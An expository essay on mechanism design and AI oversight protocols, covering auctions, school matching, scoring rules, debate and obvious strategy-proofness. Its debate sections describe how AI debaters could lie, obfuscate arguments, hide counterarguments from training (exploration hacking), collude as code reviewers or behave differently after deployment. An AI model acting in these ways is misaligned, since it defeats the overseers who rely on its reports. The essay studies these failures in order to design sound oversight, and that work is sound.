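# Do incentive-compatible oversight protocols elicit truthful reports from agents that misperceive incentives?

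## What incentive-compatible protocols promise and how a reporter can misread them

Rules that ask people for information only they hold are incentive-compatible when honest reporting is the best strategy for whoever is answering. The idea comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works out rules that would bring it about. Economists have used it to sell radio spectrum, place children in public schools and match new doctors with hospitals. Since 2018, AI researchers have been trying to use it for oversight by writing protocols under which a capable AI system gets the most reward by telling a less capable judge the truth.

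In either use, the designer proves that honesty is the reporter's best strategy and then expects honest reports. The proof assumes that the reporter understands the rules and acts on them, but real reporters often don't. A bidder can believe that she will pay her own bid when she will pay someone else's, and an AI debater can behave as if a judge would fall for a bluff that the judge would see through. How useful the guarantee is in such cases depends partly on its type, since "incentive-compatible" covers guarantees of quite different strength.

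### Strong and weak guarantees

The reporter is the person or AI system whose private information or belief someone wants. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns reports into outcomes and payments. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, write it as a function $f$ that takes everybody's reported preferences and returns an outcome. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every participant $i$, every true preference $\succ_i$, every false one $\succ'_i$ and every set of reports $\succ_{-i}$ by the others,

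$$f_i(\succ_i, \succ_{-i}) \succeq_i f_i(\succ'_i, \succ_{-i})$$

The left side is what $i$ gets by reporting honestly and the right side is what $i$ gets by misreporting, both judged by $i$'s true preferences. The condition has to hold for every set of reports by the others, including foolish and malicious ones, so a participant in a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't need any belief about what the others will do.

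Equilibrium incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If honesty is only an equilibrium strategy, it is a best reply when the other players play their equilibrium strategies, but it may be a poor choice when they don't.

Neither definition mentions what the reporter understands. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, traces this omission to the field's early years, when economists treated mechanisms as metaphors for everyday trade. People can haggle competently in shops without recognising an economist's model of haggling. The omission began to matter once economists were writing the rules of real auctions. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, therefore proposed a further requirement for mechanisms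 that ask people for their beliefs. A mechanism is behaviourally incentive compatible if real reporters mostly tell the truth, given the incentives as presented. Unlike the theoretical property, which can be proved, this one can only be established by experiment.

### The second-price auction

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays if she wins.

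Suppose a bidder values an item at 30 but bids 24, as if the winner paid its own bid. Bidding below her value would make sense under that rule, because winning with a bid of 30 would leave her no profit. Under the real rule, the winner pays the highest rival bid. If that bid is 27, she loses an item she could have had for 27 and forgoes a gain of 3. If it is 20, she wins and pays 20, as she would have with a bid of 30. If it is above 30, she loses with either bid, and she would not want to win at that price. Bidding above her value doesn't help either. A bid of 36 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 30 and 36, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding her true value is therefore at least as good as any alternative whatever her rivals do, which makes the auction strategy-proof.

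The mistake costs her little, though. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 60, an honest bidder gains 7.5 on average and the shader gains 7.2. She has understated her value by a fifth and lost 4 percent of her expected profit. Nine times in ten, her bid leads to the same result as an honest one, so she will be slow to learn from experience.

### Deferred acceptance

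Deferred acceptance matches applicants with schools or hospitals. Every applicant hands in a ranked list, and every school has a priority order over applicants. An unmatched applicant proposes to the highest school on her list that has not yet rejected her. The school provisionally keeps the highest-priority applicant who has proposed so far and turns the others away. This repeats until no applicant has a proposal left to make, and the places then become final.

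Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal apply to three schools with one place each. Ana and Ben both rank North first, South second and East third, while Cal ranks South first, North second and East third. North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cal. South gives priority to Ana, then Cal, then Ben. Ana proposes to North, which holds her until Ben proposes and displaces her. Cal provisionally holds the place at South, but Ana proposes there next and displaces him because she has higher priority. Cal then proposes to North, which rejects him in favor of Ben, so he ends up at East.

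Ana might have worried that asking for North first would make her lose South. She would have been right if South's acceptance of Cal had been final, but it was provisional, so she gets South anyway. A "safe" list with South on top would have gained her nothing. If Ben's favourite had been East, that list would have hurt her, because North would have stayed free and she would have got South instead.

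Gonczarowski and colleagues give a short argument that no false list can help Ana. It starts with a hypothetical run of the procedure that leaves her out and has the schools propose. Her "menu" is every school that ranks her above the applicant it ends up with in that run, and deferred acceptance gives her whichever school on the menu she ranked highest. In the example, the run without Ana puts Ben at North and Cal at South and leaves East empty, so her menu is South and East. Ana's list affects only which school she gets from the menu, not what is on it, so she does best by ranking the schools honestly. The guarantee covers only the side that proposes in the actual procedure, here the applicants.

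### Scoring rules

A proper scoring rule pays for probability forecasts in such a way that a forecaster's expected payment is highest when she states what she believes. The Brier score is the standard case. It charges the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $r$ expects to lose

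$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

Her report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $r = p$. If she believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected loss is 0.21.

Now suppose she thinks the penalty is the absolute error. A report of 0.7 would then have an expected loss of 0.42, so she reports 1.0, which has the lowest expected loss, 0.30. Under the actual squared penalty, her expected loss is also 0.30, which is 0.09 more than if she had truthfully reported 0.7. She optimised correctly for the wrong rule, and anyone who reads her forecast will think she is certain.

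The guarantee holds whatever happens in the world, but it assumes a forecaster who maximises her expected score. A risk-averse forecaster may prefer to report 0.5 and lose exactly 0.25 whichever way the event turns out, rather than take a gamble with a slightly better average. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* presents a fix. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if her prediction error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. With only two possible prizes, a more accurate report raises her chance of winning the better one, so her best report no longer depends on her attitude to risk. This solves the problem in theory, but Danz and colleagues found in their experiments that the rule still fails their behavioural test.

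### Debate and recursive oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for overseeing AI systems that know more than their judge. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human picks the winner.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any one of these statements might have felt sure and been wrong. The prospect of a reply is supposed to remove the incentive to give a bad answer, but it does so only if the opponent can find the reply and the judge can follow it.

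Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they say whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium guarantee like this is the weaker kind. Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalized this hope in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, which calls a debate "truth promoting" to within a margin $\epsilon$ if the winning answer is always within $\epsilon$ of the truth when both sides play equilibrium strategies. In their toy model, each statement reveals one fact, and debate finds the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds. With fewer rounds, finding the truth is not guaranteed, even if both debaters play perfectly.

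Recursive oversight breaks a hard question into smaller ones until a limited judge can check one of them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes a version in which a human splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the human combines the subanswers. The model then learns from this combined system as it would from the human alone. This version has no opponent to challenge the answers, so the reliability of the result depends on which subquestions the human chooses and whether the copies answer honestly.

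Debate can be recursive too, with the opponent doing the searching. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty steps. The judge only does some addition and one primality test, but Bob must know at every step which half's count is false.

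Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater can't find the flaw, even if both know that one exists. In their remedy, one debater proposes subclaims, the other assigns probabilities to them, and the first must then show where a probability is wrong. They count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering system to answer almost all questions correctly. Their equilibria allow for approximate best responses, which are strategies whose expected reward is within a stated margin of the best available.

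Protocols differ in how much computing power the debaters need. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the original scheme works for debaters with unlimited computing power, and a later one works for limited debaters on a narrower class of problems. In the later scheme, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even if its computation is bounded.

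*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures that advantage by comparing the score an AI agent earns by arguing for the true answer with the score it earns by arguing for the false one. If a judge gives the truthful agent a probability of 0.8 and the lying agent 0.6, the truthful agent's log score is higher by about 0.29. An incentive can favour truth and still be small, as with the shaded bid.

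For an AI system, it is also less clear what "best strategy" means. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write that an AI system's "preferences" could literally be its rewards, or could be shorthand for choices coherent enough to describe as if the system were maximising something. They also widen incentive compatibility, because AI agents act as well as report. Their framework requires that an agent do best by honestly reporting its type (its abilities, information and aims) and then following the recommended action. The designer therefore has to ensure that an agent can't do better by lying about its abilities and then disobeying.

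Even when a debate always ends in the right verdict, a debater can choose among many true and winning arguments and use that choice to shape what the judge learns about other matters, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The guarantees discussed here cover only the answer to the question asked.

### Four ways to go wrong

The bidder who values an item at 30 and writes down 24 could have reached that number by at least four routes.

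She may have misread the rules and think that the winner pays their own bid. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) blamed this kind of mistake when a simple experiment failed to recover a preference they already knew. Some subjects had misunderstood the game form, the rules that link choices to payoffs. The forecaster who mistakes squared error for absolute error has also misunderstood the game form.

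She may instead know the rules but hold a false belief about somebody else. No belief about rival bids can justify shading in a strategy-proof auction, but a belief about the auctioneer can. Suppose she wrongly thinks the auctioneer will open the envelopes and plant a fake bid just under the highest one. She would then expect to pay roughly her own bid if she won, so bidding 24 would be reasonable.

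Equilibrium protocols are much more vulnerable to false beliefs about other players, because whether honesty is the better strategy depends on how the other side ordinarily behaves. Suppose a debater would win 60 percent of the time by answering honestly, and would win with a lie whenever the opponent fails to refute it. The opponent refutes such lies 70 percent of the time, so lying wins only 30 percent of the time. A debater who believes the refutation rate is 30 percent expects lying to win 70 percent of the time, and so lies despite understanding every rule. A debater can also misjudge the judge, though in that case it is less clear whether the mistake is about people or about rules. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as one of the settings of the game, which would make a false belief about what convinces the judge a false belief about the rules.

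The bidder may also fail to work out her best reply. Even if she knows the payment rule and trusts the auctioneer, she still has to compare bids of 24 and 30 against each possible rival bid. Li's stricter standard of obvious strategy-proofness is meant to spare her this reasoning. Players can fail in this way even when they fully understand the rules, as in chess, which Li uses as an example. In some positions one side can force a win whatever the other does, but human players often miss the winning line that strong computers find. An honest debater who can't locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument has a similar problem.

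Finally, her bid of 24 may just be habit. She has bought furniture at flea markets for years and never opens with her top price. She could explain the second-price rule correctly if asked, but she bid as she always does. Li warns that new market designs can be "deceptively familiar", so that participants apply rules of thumb that do not suit the new design. For example, Ana's safe list would suit a school system in which early acceptances are final.

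A misperceived incentive is a false belief about how one's report affects one's reward, so strictly speaking only the misread rules and the false beliefs about others qualify. A bidder who can't do the comparison, or never thinks to, may have no false belief. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer explanation of the payment rule could help a bidder who misread it but wouldn't help one who suspects the auctioneer. An observer can't tell from the bid alone which of the two made it.

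### Ignorance, and rules that pay for misreports

A misreport is a report that differs from what the reporter believes or prefers, so an honest report of a mistaken belief is not a misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 0.7 when it is actually 0.5, and she reports 0.7. Her average Brier loss is 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a colleague who correctly reports 0.5, but the scoring rule has still elicited her belief, as intended. Mistaken beliefs matter more in debate, because the judge wants the truth and two debaters who share an error have no reason to expose it. Kovařík and Carey avoid this problem in their basic model by letting both debaters see the true state of the world.

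Some protocols reward misreporting, and a reporter who is dishonest under them has perceived the incentive correctly. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study a case close to AI oversight, in which an agent receives a proper score for its forecast and a second payment if the forecast leads to approval. The second payment can outweigh the score's incentive for honesty.

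The official description of a mechanism doesn't settle which case applies. The National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates in their first jobs, used to run deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. It told students that honest ranking was in their interest. This was false, though Li considers it a genuine mistake, and a student who doubted the claim saw her incentives more accurately than one who believed it. The program now has the applicants propose, with an adjustment for couples that slightly weakens strategy-proofness. In computational experiments, the chance that an applicant could gain by misreporting was about 1 in 10,000.

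## The view that a correct incentive is enough

A designer can accept that reporters misread rules and still think this matters little, as long as honesty is their best strategy. On this view, reporters will eventually respond to a correct incentive even if they can't explain it, because mistakes leave them worse off, because they improve with practice or, in the case of an AI system, because training rewards the honest answer. The view originated with a theorem from the 1970s.

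### The revelation principle

Leonid Hurwicz introduced the general concept of incentive compatibility in 1972. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently within a decade, made the concept central. Myerson (2007) states the principle in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, as the result that any rational equilibrium of any institution is equivalent to a plan in which everyone reports honestly to a trustworthy mediator and then does what the mediator recommends.

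The proof starts with any set of rules and an equilibrium in which people lie. It replaces the rules with a mediator who asks each person in confidence for their private information, works out the lies they would have told, and feeds those lies into the old rules. If somebody could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by telling a different lie under the old rules, so the old behaviour was not an equilibrium.

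In a bargaining example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at either \$0 or \$80, and a buyer values it at either \$100 or \$20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks for both values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of \$0 lies, because he expects a profit of \$45 from claiming \$80 and \$30 from honesty.

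Suppose the seller always claims \$80 and the buyer always tells the truth. Neither can do better given what the other does, so this is an equilibrium. A buyer who values the object at \$100 gets it for \$90, and a buyer who values it at \$20 goes without. A mediator can produce the same result by ignoring the seller's report and asking the buyer for \$90. The seller then gains nothing by lying, because the mediator already sets the price his lie would have produced.

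If a designer can get a result with any set of rules, they can also get it with rules under which honesty is an equilibrium. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the prize committee's background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this result turned a search through every conceivable institution into a well-defined mathematical problem. The theorist finds the best plan among those that ask people directly for their information and under which nobody gains by lying, then translates it into a realistic institution.

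The proof assumes that people were playing an equilibrium under the old rules and will play the honest one under the new rules. According to the Academy's paper, the standard model treats them as expected-utility maximisers. They also have to be right about how the others play. The principle therefore shows that honesty is a sensible target if reporters aren't confused, but not that confused reporters will tell the truth.

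It also leaves open whether the new rules have other, worse equilibria. Eric Maskin took up that problem in 1977 and looked for mechanisms whose equilibria are all good. Designers of debate protocols have adopted the same standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if *every* equilibrium is good, but this criterion still assumes that the debaters reach an equilibrium.

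Optimal design can also make the incentive for honesty very small. Myerson improves on the halfway price with a plan that makes trade as likely as possible without making lying more profitable than honesty. A seller with a value of \$0 or a buyer with a value of \$100 is called eager. If both are eager, they trade at \$50. If only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager one \$20 better off. An eager seller then expects \$33.33 from either honesty or lying, because the plan gives up any margin in favor of honesty to get more trades. A seller who understands every rule but puts the chance of an eager buyer at 60 percent instead of 50 expects \$36.67 from honesty and \$40 from lying, so he lies.

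### Costly mistakes get corrected

The usual reply is that people notice mistakes that cause them large losses. A bidder who keeps paying more than things are worth to her has a reason to ask what she is doing wrong, or to take advice. The mistakes that persist should then mostly be ones that cause small losses to the people who make them, and these should do little harm.

School choice offers some support for this view. According to the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), most documented mistakes in strategy-proof school matching rarely change which schools students are assigned to. For example, an applicant who leaves out a school that would never have admitted her has misreported her preferences, but the assignment stays the same. The survey also describes a solution concept called robust equilibrium, which allows applicants to make any mistake that does them arbitrarily little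 harm. Under deferred acceptance with strict, known priorities, the resulting assignment closely approximates the one that truthful lists would have produced.

This is a good defence of using deferred acceptance to assign places, but a much weaker defence of using it to find out what applicants want. The list is still false, and anyone who used it to estimate demand for the missing school would get the wrong number. The survey therefore treats these mistakes as a reason to infer preferences from the final assignment without assuming that the lists are honest. An overseer often can't do that, because they want the report itself. If a forecaster says 1.0 when she believes 0.7, she misleads the reader even if her own expected loss is small.

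The cost of a mistake can also fall on someone else. Suppose the bidder who shades her bid from 30 to 24 faces a rival bid of 50. The rival wins either way but pays 24 instead of 30. The seller receives 6 less, but the bidder loses nothing, so the result doesn't show her that she made a mistake.

This lack of feedback is common under strategy-proof rules, because honesty often earns no more than the alternatives. With the spread of rival bids assumed earlier, more than a third of bidders who shaded like this would go ten auctions without missing a profit. When one of them wins at a price of 20, she makes a profit of 10 and may well credit her low bid. When she loses to a bid of 27, she can't work out what a bid of 30 would have earned her unless the auctioneer publishes the price.

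Laboratory bidders don't seem to correct themselves quickly. Li describes a 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which subjects who knew exactly what a prize was worth to them bid in thirty consecutive second-price auctions. The price matched the second-highest value, as it would if everyone bid honestly, in at most a fifth of the auctions, and it was still far from that prediction at the end. Many people get fewer than thirty attempts. Li points out that in school choice and some high-stakes auctions, some participants take part only once. They might learn from earlier participants, who will have little to pass on if a misreport seldom changes the result.

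### Practice without understanding

A more careful learner can do better than Kagel's subjects without understanding the rules any better. Suppose a player chooses among $N$ options in each of $T$ rounds. Write $u_t(k)$ for what option $k$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the option the player actually chose. The player's external regret is

$$R_T = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(k) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)$$

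A player's regret, $R_T$, is the total the player would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout, minus what the player did earn. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, shrink towards zero whatever the opponents do. One of the simplest, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, adds random noise to each option's past total and picks the option with the highest result. It needs a record of what each option would have earned, but it doesn't need to model why.

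*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to debate, where the options are all the statements a debater could make. With rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm's expected regret over $T$ debates with $N$ options grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. The logarithm keeps this bound manageable even when there are very many options. If a statement takes 1,000 bits to write down, there are $2^{1000}$ options, but $\ln N$ is only about 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 debates, which is feasible for a machine.

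The hard part is finding the leader among $2^{1000}$ statements. Chen and colleagues assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play after adding noise to the payoffs. Without the noise, even an exact best-reply oracle can leave an efficient algorithm with regret that grows with $\sqrt{N}$, which is far too large in debate. In practice, a language model would have to stand in for the oracle. A debater that can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument is not returning best replies, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case that most worries the designers of debate.

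Even a perfect no-regret learner may never become honest. The algorithm ensures only that a bidder earns about as much as she would have by bidding honestly, so it doesn't correct a false bid that earns the same. If the highest rival bid is 20 every week, our bidder can keep bidding 24 forever with no regret.

Vanishing regret guarantees less when several players are learning at once. If they all have vanishing external regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option. This set includes every Nash equilibrium and can include many other patterns. Internal regret is a stricter standard, based on whether a player would have gained by replacing one option with another every time they used it. If all the players have vanishing internal regret, their play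 approaches a smaller set, the correlated equilibria, but this set can still contain outcomes that are useless to an overseer. Suppose a scheme rewards two AI code reviewers whenever their verdicts match. If both always approve the code, neither would gain by changing its behavior alone, even to review honestly, so both have no regret by either measure and the overseer learns nothing about the code.

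Debate is a more favourable case because it is zero-sum. By a standard result, if both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low regret, their *average* strategies over the whole run form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their latest strategies may not, since play can circle the equilibrium without settling. This matters because a developer would normally deploy the final model rather than one drawn at random from all its earlier versions.

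Irving and colleagues were aware of the problem. They hoped that self-play with some version of gradient descent would find approximate equilibria and that training would be stable around them. They worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent. They were encouraged by the success of self-play in Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. This is probably the best evidence that agents can learn to respond to an incentive without understanding it, though the rules of Go determine the winner, so a player cannot win by persuading a judge.

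### Reward selects the behaviour

A defender of this view can argue that an AI system doesn't have to perceive its incentives correctly for them to work. The debater in the earlier example wins 60 percent of the time with honesty and 30 percent with lies, but believes that lies do better. A person with that belief would go on lying until enough defeats changed her mind. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a high reward follows it, so a model in training should come to lie less even if its belief doesn't change, because lies win less often.

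In the simplest model, the debater answers honestly with probability $p$, and training adjusts one parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Training pushes $\theta$ uphill on expected reward $E$, whose slope is

$$\frac{dE}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(0.6 - 0.3)$$

The win rates in the formula are the real ones. What the model believes about them appears nowhere.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this reasoning as a main support for an argument that a developer might one day offer for the safety of an AI research agent. They expect debaters to approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play, and they want a protocol whose equilibrium is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise take their theorems to mean that standard training methods that converge to equilibrium would produce correct answers. They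 add that a developer could use the average payoff of the debater who gives the answer to tell whether training had worked. This check is attractive because it replaces guesses about what the model understands with a number anyone can check, but it requires a well-trained opponent, since a debater with a wrong answer can also score well against a weak one.

Under this formula, selection can fail when honest answers are rare. The slope is 0.075 when the model is honest half the time, but only about 0.003 when it is honest one time in a hundred. If the chance of an honest answer is one in a million and training consists of 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that the model never gives an honest answer for the reward to reinforce. A language model is unlikely to start out that dishonest about ordinary questions, but its initial chance of producing the one obscure counterargument that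 would expose a lie might well be that low. Selection is also weak if honesty wins only slightly more often than lying, even when the model tries both.

Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want humans to know about. A model would need a fairly accurate understanding of its own training to do this. So the claim that perception doesn't matter is strongest for models that perceive very little, and it weakens as models understand more about how training changes them.

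They say a developer would still have to show that debaters of realistic size can reach a good equilibrium, and that training has converged near that equilibrium rather than at a local optimum. Fast algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table, which they call weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Debate is too large to write out this way. They think exploration hacking is the main remaining danger, but call this "mostly a hunch". They don't yet know how to guarantee that a model has explored enough, which they call a major gap.

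As one check, they suggest freezing one debater while continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward holds up, that is some evidence that the frozen debater wasn't exploration hacking. They would also keep training the system throughout deployment, because a model that played its best strategy in training might stop doing so once it no longer received rewards.

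## The view that the reporter must be able to see the incentive

Practice and training correct mistakes only over many rounds with informative feedback. A family that ranks schools once gets neither the repetition nor the feedback, and has to rely on the rules and the designer's word. Li concludes that incentive compatibility in theory is often not enough, because participants have to see for themselves that honesty is in their interest. A reporter who can check the incentive herself also doesn't have to trust the designer's claims, which are sometimes false. Besides the residency match, Li cites Google, which wrongly claimed that its early auctions for internet advertising were strategy-proof.

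On this view, an incentive guarantee counts only if the people it applies to can recognise it. The designer therefore has to account for the limits of their reasoning, which economists have modelled in several ways.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gave a formal version of this demand. It applies to a mechanism written out as a game, move by move. An information set is a point where a player has to choose, knowing only what she has observed so far. Compare her honest strategy $S_i$ with some other strategy $S'_i$. Their earliest points of departure are the information sets that she could reach under either strategy and where the two first tell her to do different things. The honest strategy is obviously dominant if, for every $S'_i$ and every earliest point of departure $I_i$,

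$$\sup_{h \in I_i,\, S_{-i},\, d_c} u_i(h, S'_i, S_{-i}, d_c) \;\le\; \inf_{h \in I_i,\, S_{-i},\, d_c} u_i(h, S_i, S_{-i}, d_c)$$

Here $h$ runs over the histories she can't tell apart at that point, $S_{-i}$ over everything the other players might do, and $d_c$ over the outcomes of chance events. The left side is the best that could happen to her if she departs from honesty, and the right side is the worst that could happen if she stays honest. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for every player, whatever that player's preferences.

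In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values an item at 30 could bid 30 or 36, and the two strategies first differ when she submits her bid. The worst outcome of bidding 30 is that she loses and gets 0. The best outcome of bidding 36 is that her rivals bid almost nothing and she makes a profit of nearly 30. The auction fails the test because the second outcome is better than the first. The comparison is unfair, since a bid of 30 would also have won at that low price, but to notice this she has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids.

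In an ascending clock auction, the price rises from zero and each bidder either stays in or quits for good. The last one left wins at the price where the final rival quit. Take a bidder who values the item at 30. If she quits when the clock shows 12, she gets 0 for certain. If she stays, intending to quit at 30, she gets 0 at worst. The same holds at every price up to 30. At 31, quitting still gives her 0, while winning would mean a loss. So at every price, the worst she can get by bidding honestly is at least as good as the best she can get by deviating.

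The ascending clock auction and the second-price sealed-bid auction are equivalent in standard theory, because choosing a price at which to quit amounts to choosing a sealed bid. But laboratory subjects bid honestly much more often in the clock auction. Strategy-proofness depends only on how the bidders' values determine the outcome, whereas obvious strategy-proofness also depends on how the designer runs the auction. The revelation principle therefore doesn't apply in its usual form, because if a designer replaces a clock auction with a direct question about values, the outcome stays the same but honest bidding is no longer obviously the best strategy.

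### Reporters who cannot reason case by case

Li's main theorem shows that the definition suits a reporter who knows only which outcomes can follow each of her own moves. Suppose a player prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D. Moving left leads to A or C and moving right leads to B or D, depending on an unseen opponent's move. In one version of the game, that move decides whether she chooses between A and B or between C and D, so left is better either way. In another version, she chooses between A and D or between C and B, so left is worse in the second case. A player with such limited knowledge can't tell the two versions apart. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is weakly dominant (never worse than an alternative, whatever the others do) in every game that such a player might confuse with the real one.

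The sealed second-price auction, for example, looks to her just like a third-price auction. In both, she either wins at some price no higher than her bid or loses and pays nothing. But if she values the item at 30 and her rivals bid 34 and 10 in a third-price auction, a bid of 36 wins the item for 10, while an honest bid of 30 loses. A bidder who confuses the two auctions therefore has a sensible reason to bid too high.

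The theorem doesn't cover every misreading, because it assumes that Li's limited player still knows which outcomes can follow each action. A bidder who thinks that the winner of a second-price auction pays her own bid lacks that knowledge. Her mistake is harmless in the clock auction, where the winner pays roughly the last price she agreed to, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for other mechanisms.

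A second theorem concerns reporters who suspect the designer. Li considers a planner who can make each participant only promises whose violation that participant could detect. He shows that this planner can carry out exactly the rules that have an obviously strategy-proof version. In the sealed auction, the bidder who feared a fake bid just under her own had a reason to bid below her value. In the clock auction, a fake rival might push the price up to 29, but she still gains nothing by quitting at 24.

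This protection was useful in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcast rights from television stations and auctioned radio spectrum. The Commission's software had to solve a graph-colouring problem with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million edges to find out which stations could stay on the air without interference. Most stations could not check the software, but they could still see what to do, because each received a series of falling offers and did best to quit when the offer dropped below what staying on the air was worth to it.

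### How far ahead the reporter must plan

Obvious dominance assumes that a player understands her own future moves very well, though it assumes little about how well she understands her opponents. In chess, for example, a winning strategy is obviously dominant because its worst outcome is a win and no other strategy can do better, yet human players often miss it.

*A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) therefore gives each player a planning horizon, the set of her own future moves that she can plan for at a given point. Her plan is simply dominant if its worst outcome, allowing for anything she might do beyond the horizon, is at least as good as the best outcome of doing anything else now. With an unlimited horizon, this is Li's standard. Pycia and Troyan call the standard one-step simplicity when she can plan only her next move, and strong obvious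 strategy-proofness when she can't plan at all.

The clock auction is one-step simple. At a price of 12, the bidder can plan to stay in now and quit at the next price, which guarantees her at least 0. When the next price comes, she makes the same plan again. Each plan contradicts the one before it, but following them in turn keeps her in until 30. The auction fails the strictest standard, because a bidder who can't rely on her own next move has to allow for staying in past 30 and winning at a loss. A posted price meets that standard because she makes only one choice, whether to buy.

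A winning strategy in debate can be obviously dominant without being one-step simple. Suppose Alice has given a false count of the primes below a million. If Bob names a half with a false count at each of the twenty or so steps, he is certain to win, so this strategy is obviously dominant. It isn't one-step simple, because the worst outcome of naming a half with a false count now is that he makes a mistake later and loses, while the best outcome of naming a half with a true count is that Alice makes a mistake later and he wins. These standards also don't consider whether Bob can work out which half has the false count. Pycia and Troyan mention that a planning horizon could depend on how hard a decision is to compute, but their results concern foresight.

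### What the standard rules out

Each tightening of the standard can limit what the designer achieves. Pycia and Troyan prove that, for any two lengths of foresight, in some settings a designer can achieve something with the longer-sighted players that is impossible with the shorter-sighted ones. In single-item auctions, the designer can achieve as much under one-step simplicity as under Li's standard, but less under strong obviousness. If a seller offers the item at 25 to a bidder who values it at 30, she takes it, even if the next bidder in line values it at 50. To sell it to him instead, the seller would need a process that discovers his higher value.

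Many rules have no version that meets even Li's standard. Top trading cycles, in which owners swap goods around loops of first choices, has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more people. In *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, Pycia and Troyan (2016) found that when money can't change hands, random priority, which lets people pick in a random order, is the only mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric between participants.

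Deferred acceptance has the same problem. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) shows that for some school priorities, no sequence of questions can both produce the deferred acceptance outcome and pass the test. The market with Ana, Ben and Cal becomes an example if East ranks Cal, Ben, Ana, while North still ranks Ben, Ana, Cal and South ranks Ana, Cal, Ben as before.

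Suppose the designer knows that Ana's list is either East, South, North (her true list) or North, East, South, and begins by asking her which. If she answers truthfully, she may end up at South, because Ben may also want East and has priority there. If she gives the other list, she may end up at East, because Ben may lose South to Cal, displace her from North and leave East free for her. The best outcome of lying beats the worst outcome of honesty, so the test fails. Honesty would also have got her East in the second case, but she would again have to compare the two lists case by case to see this. Similar pairs of lists create the same problem for Ben and Cal, so starting with one of them doesn't help.

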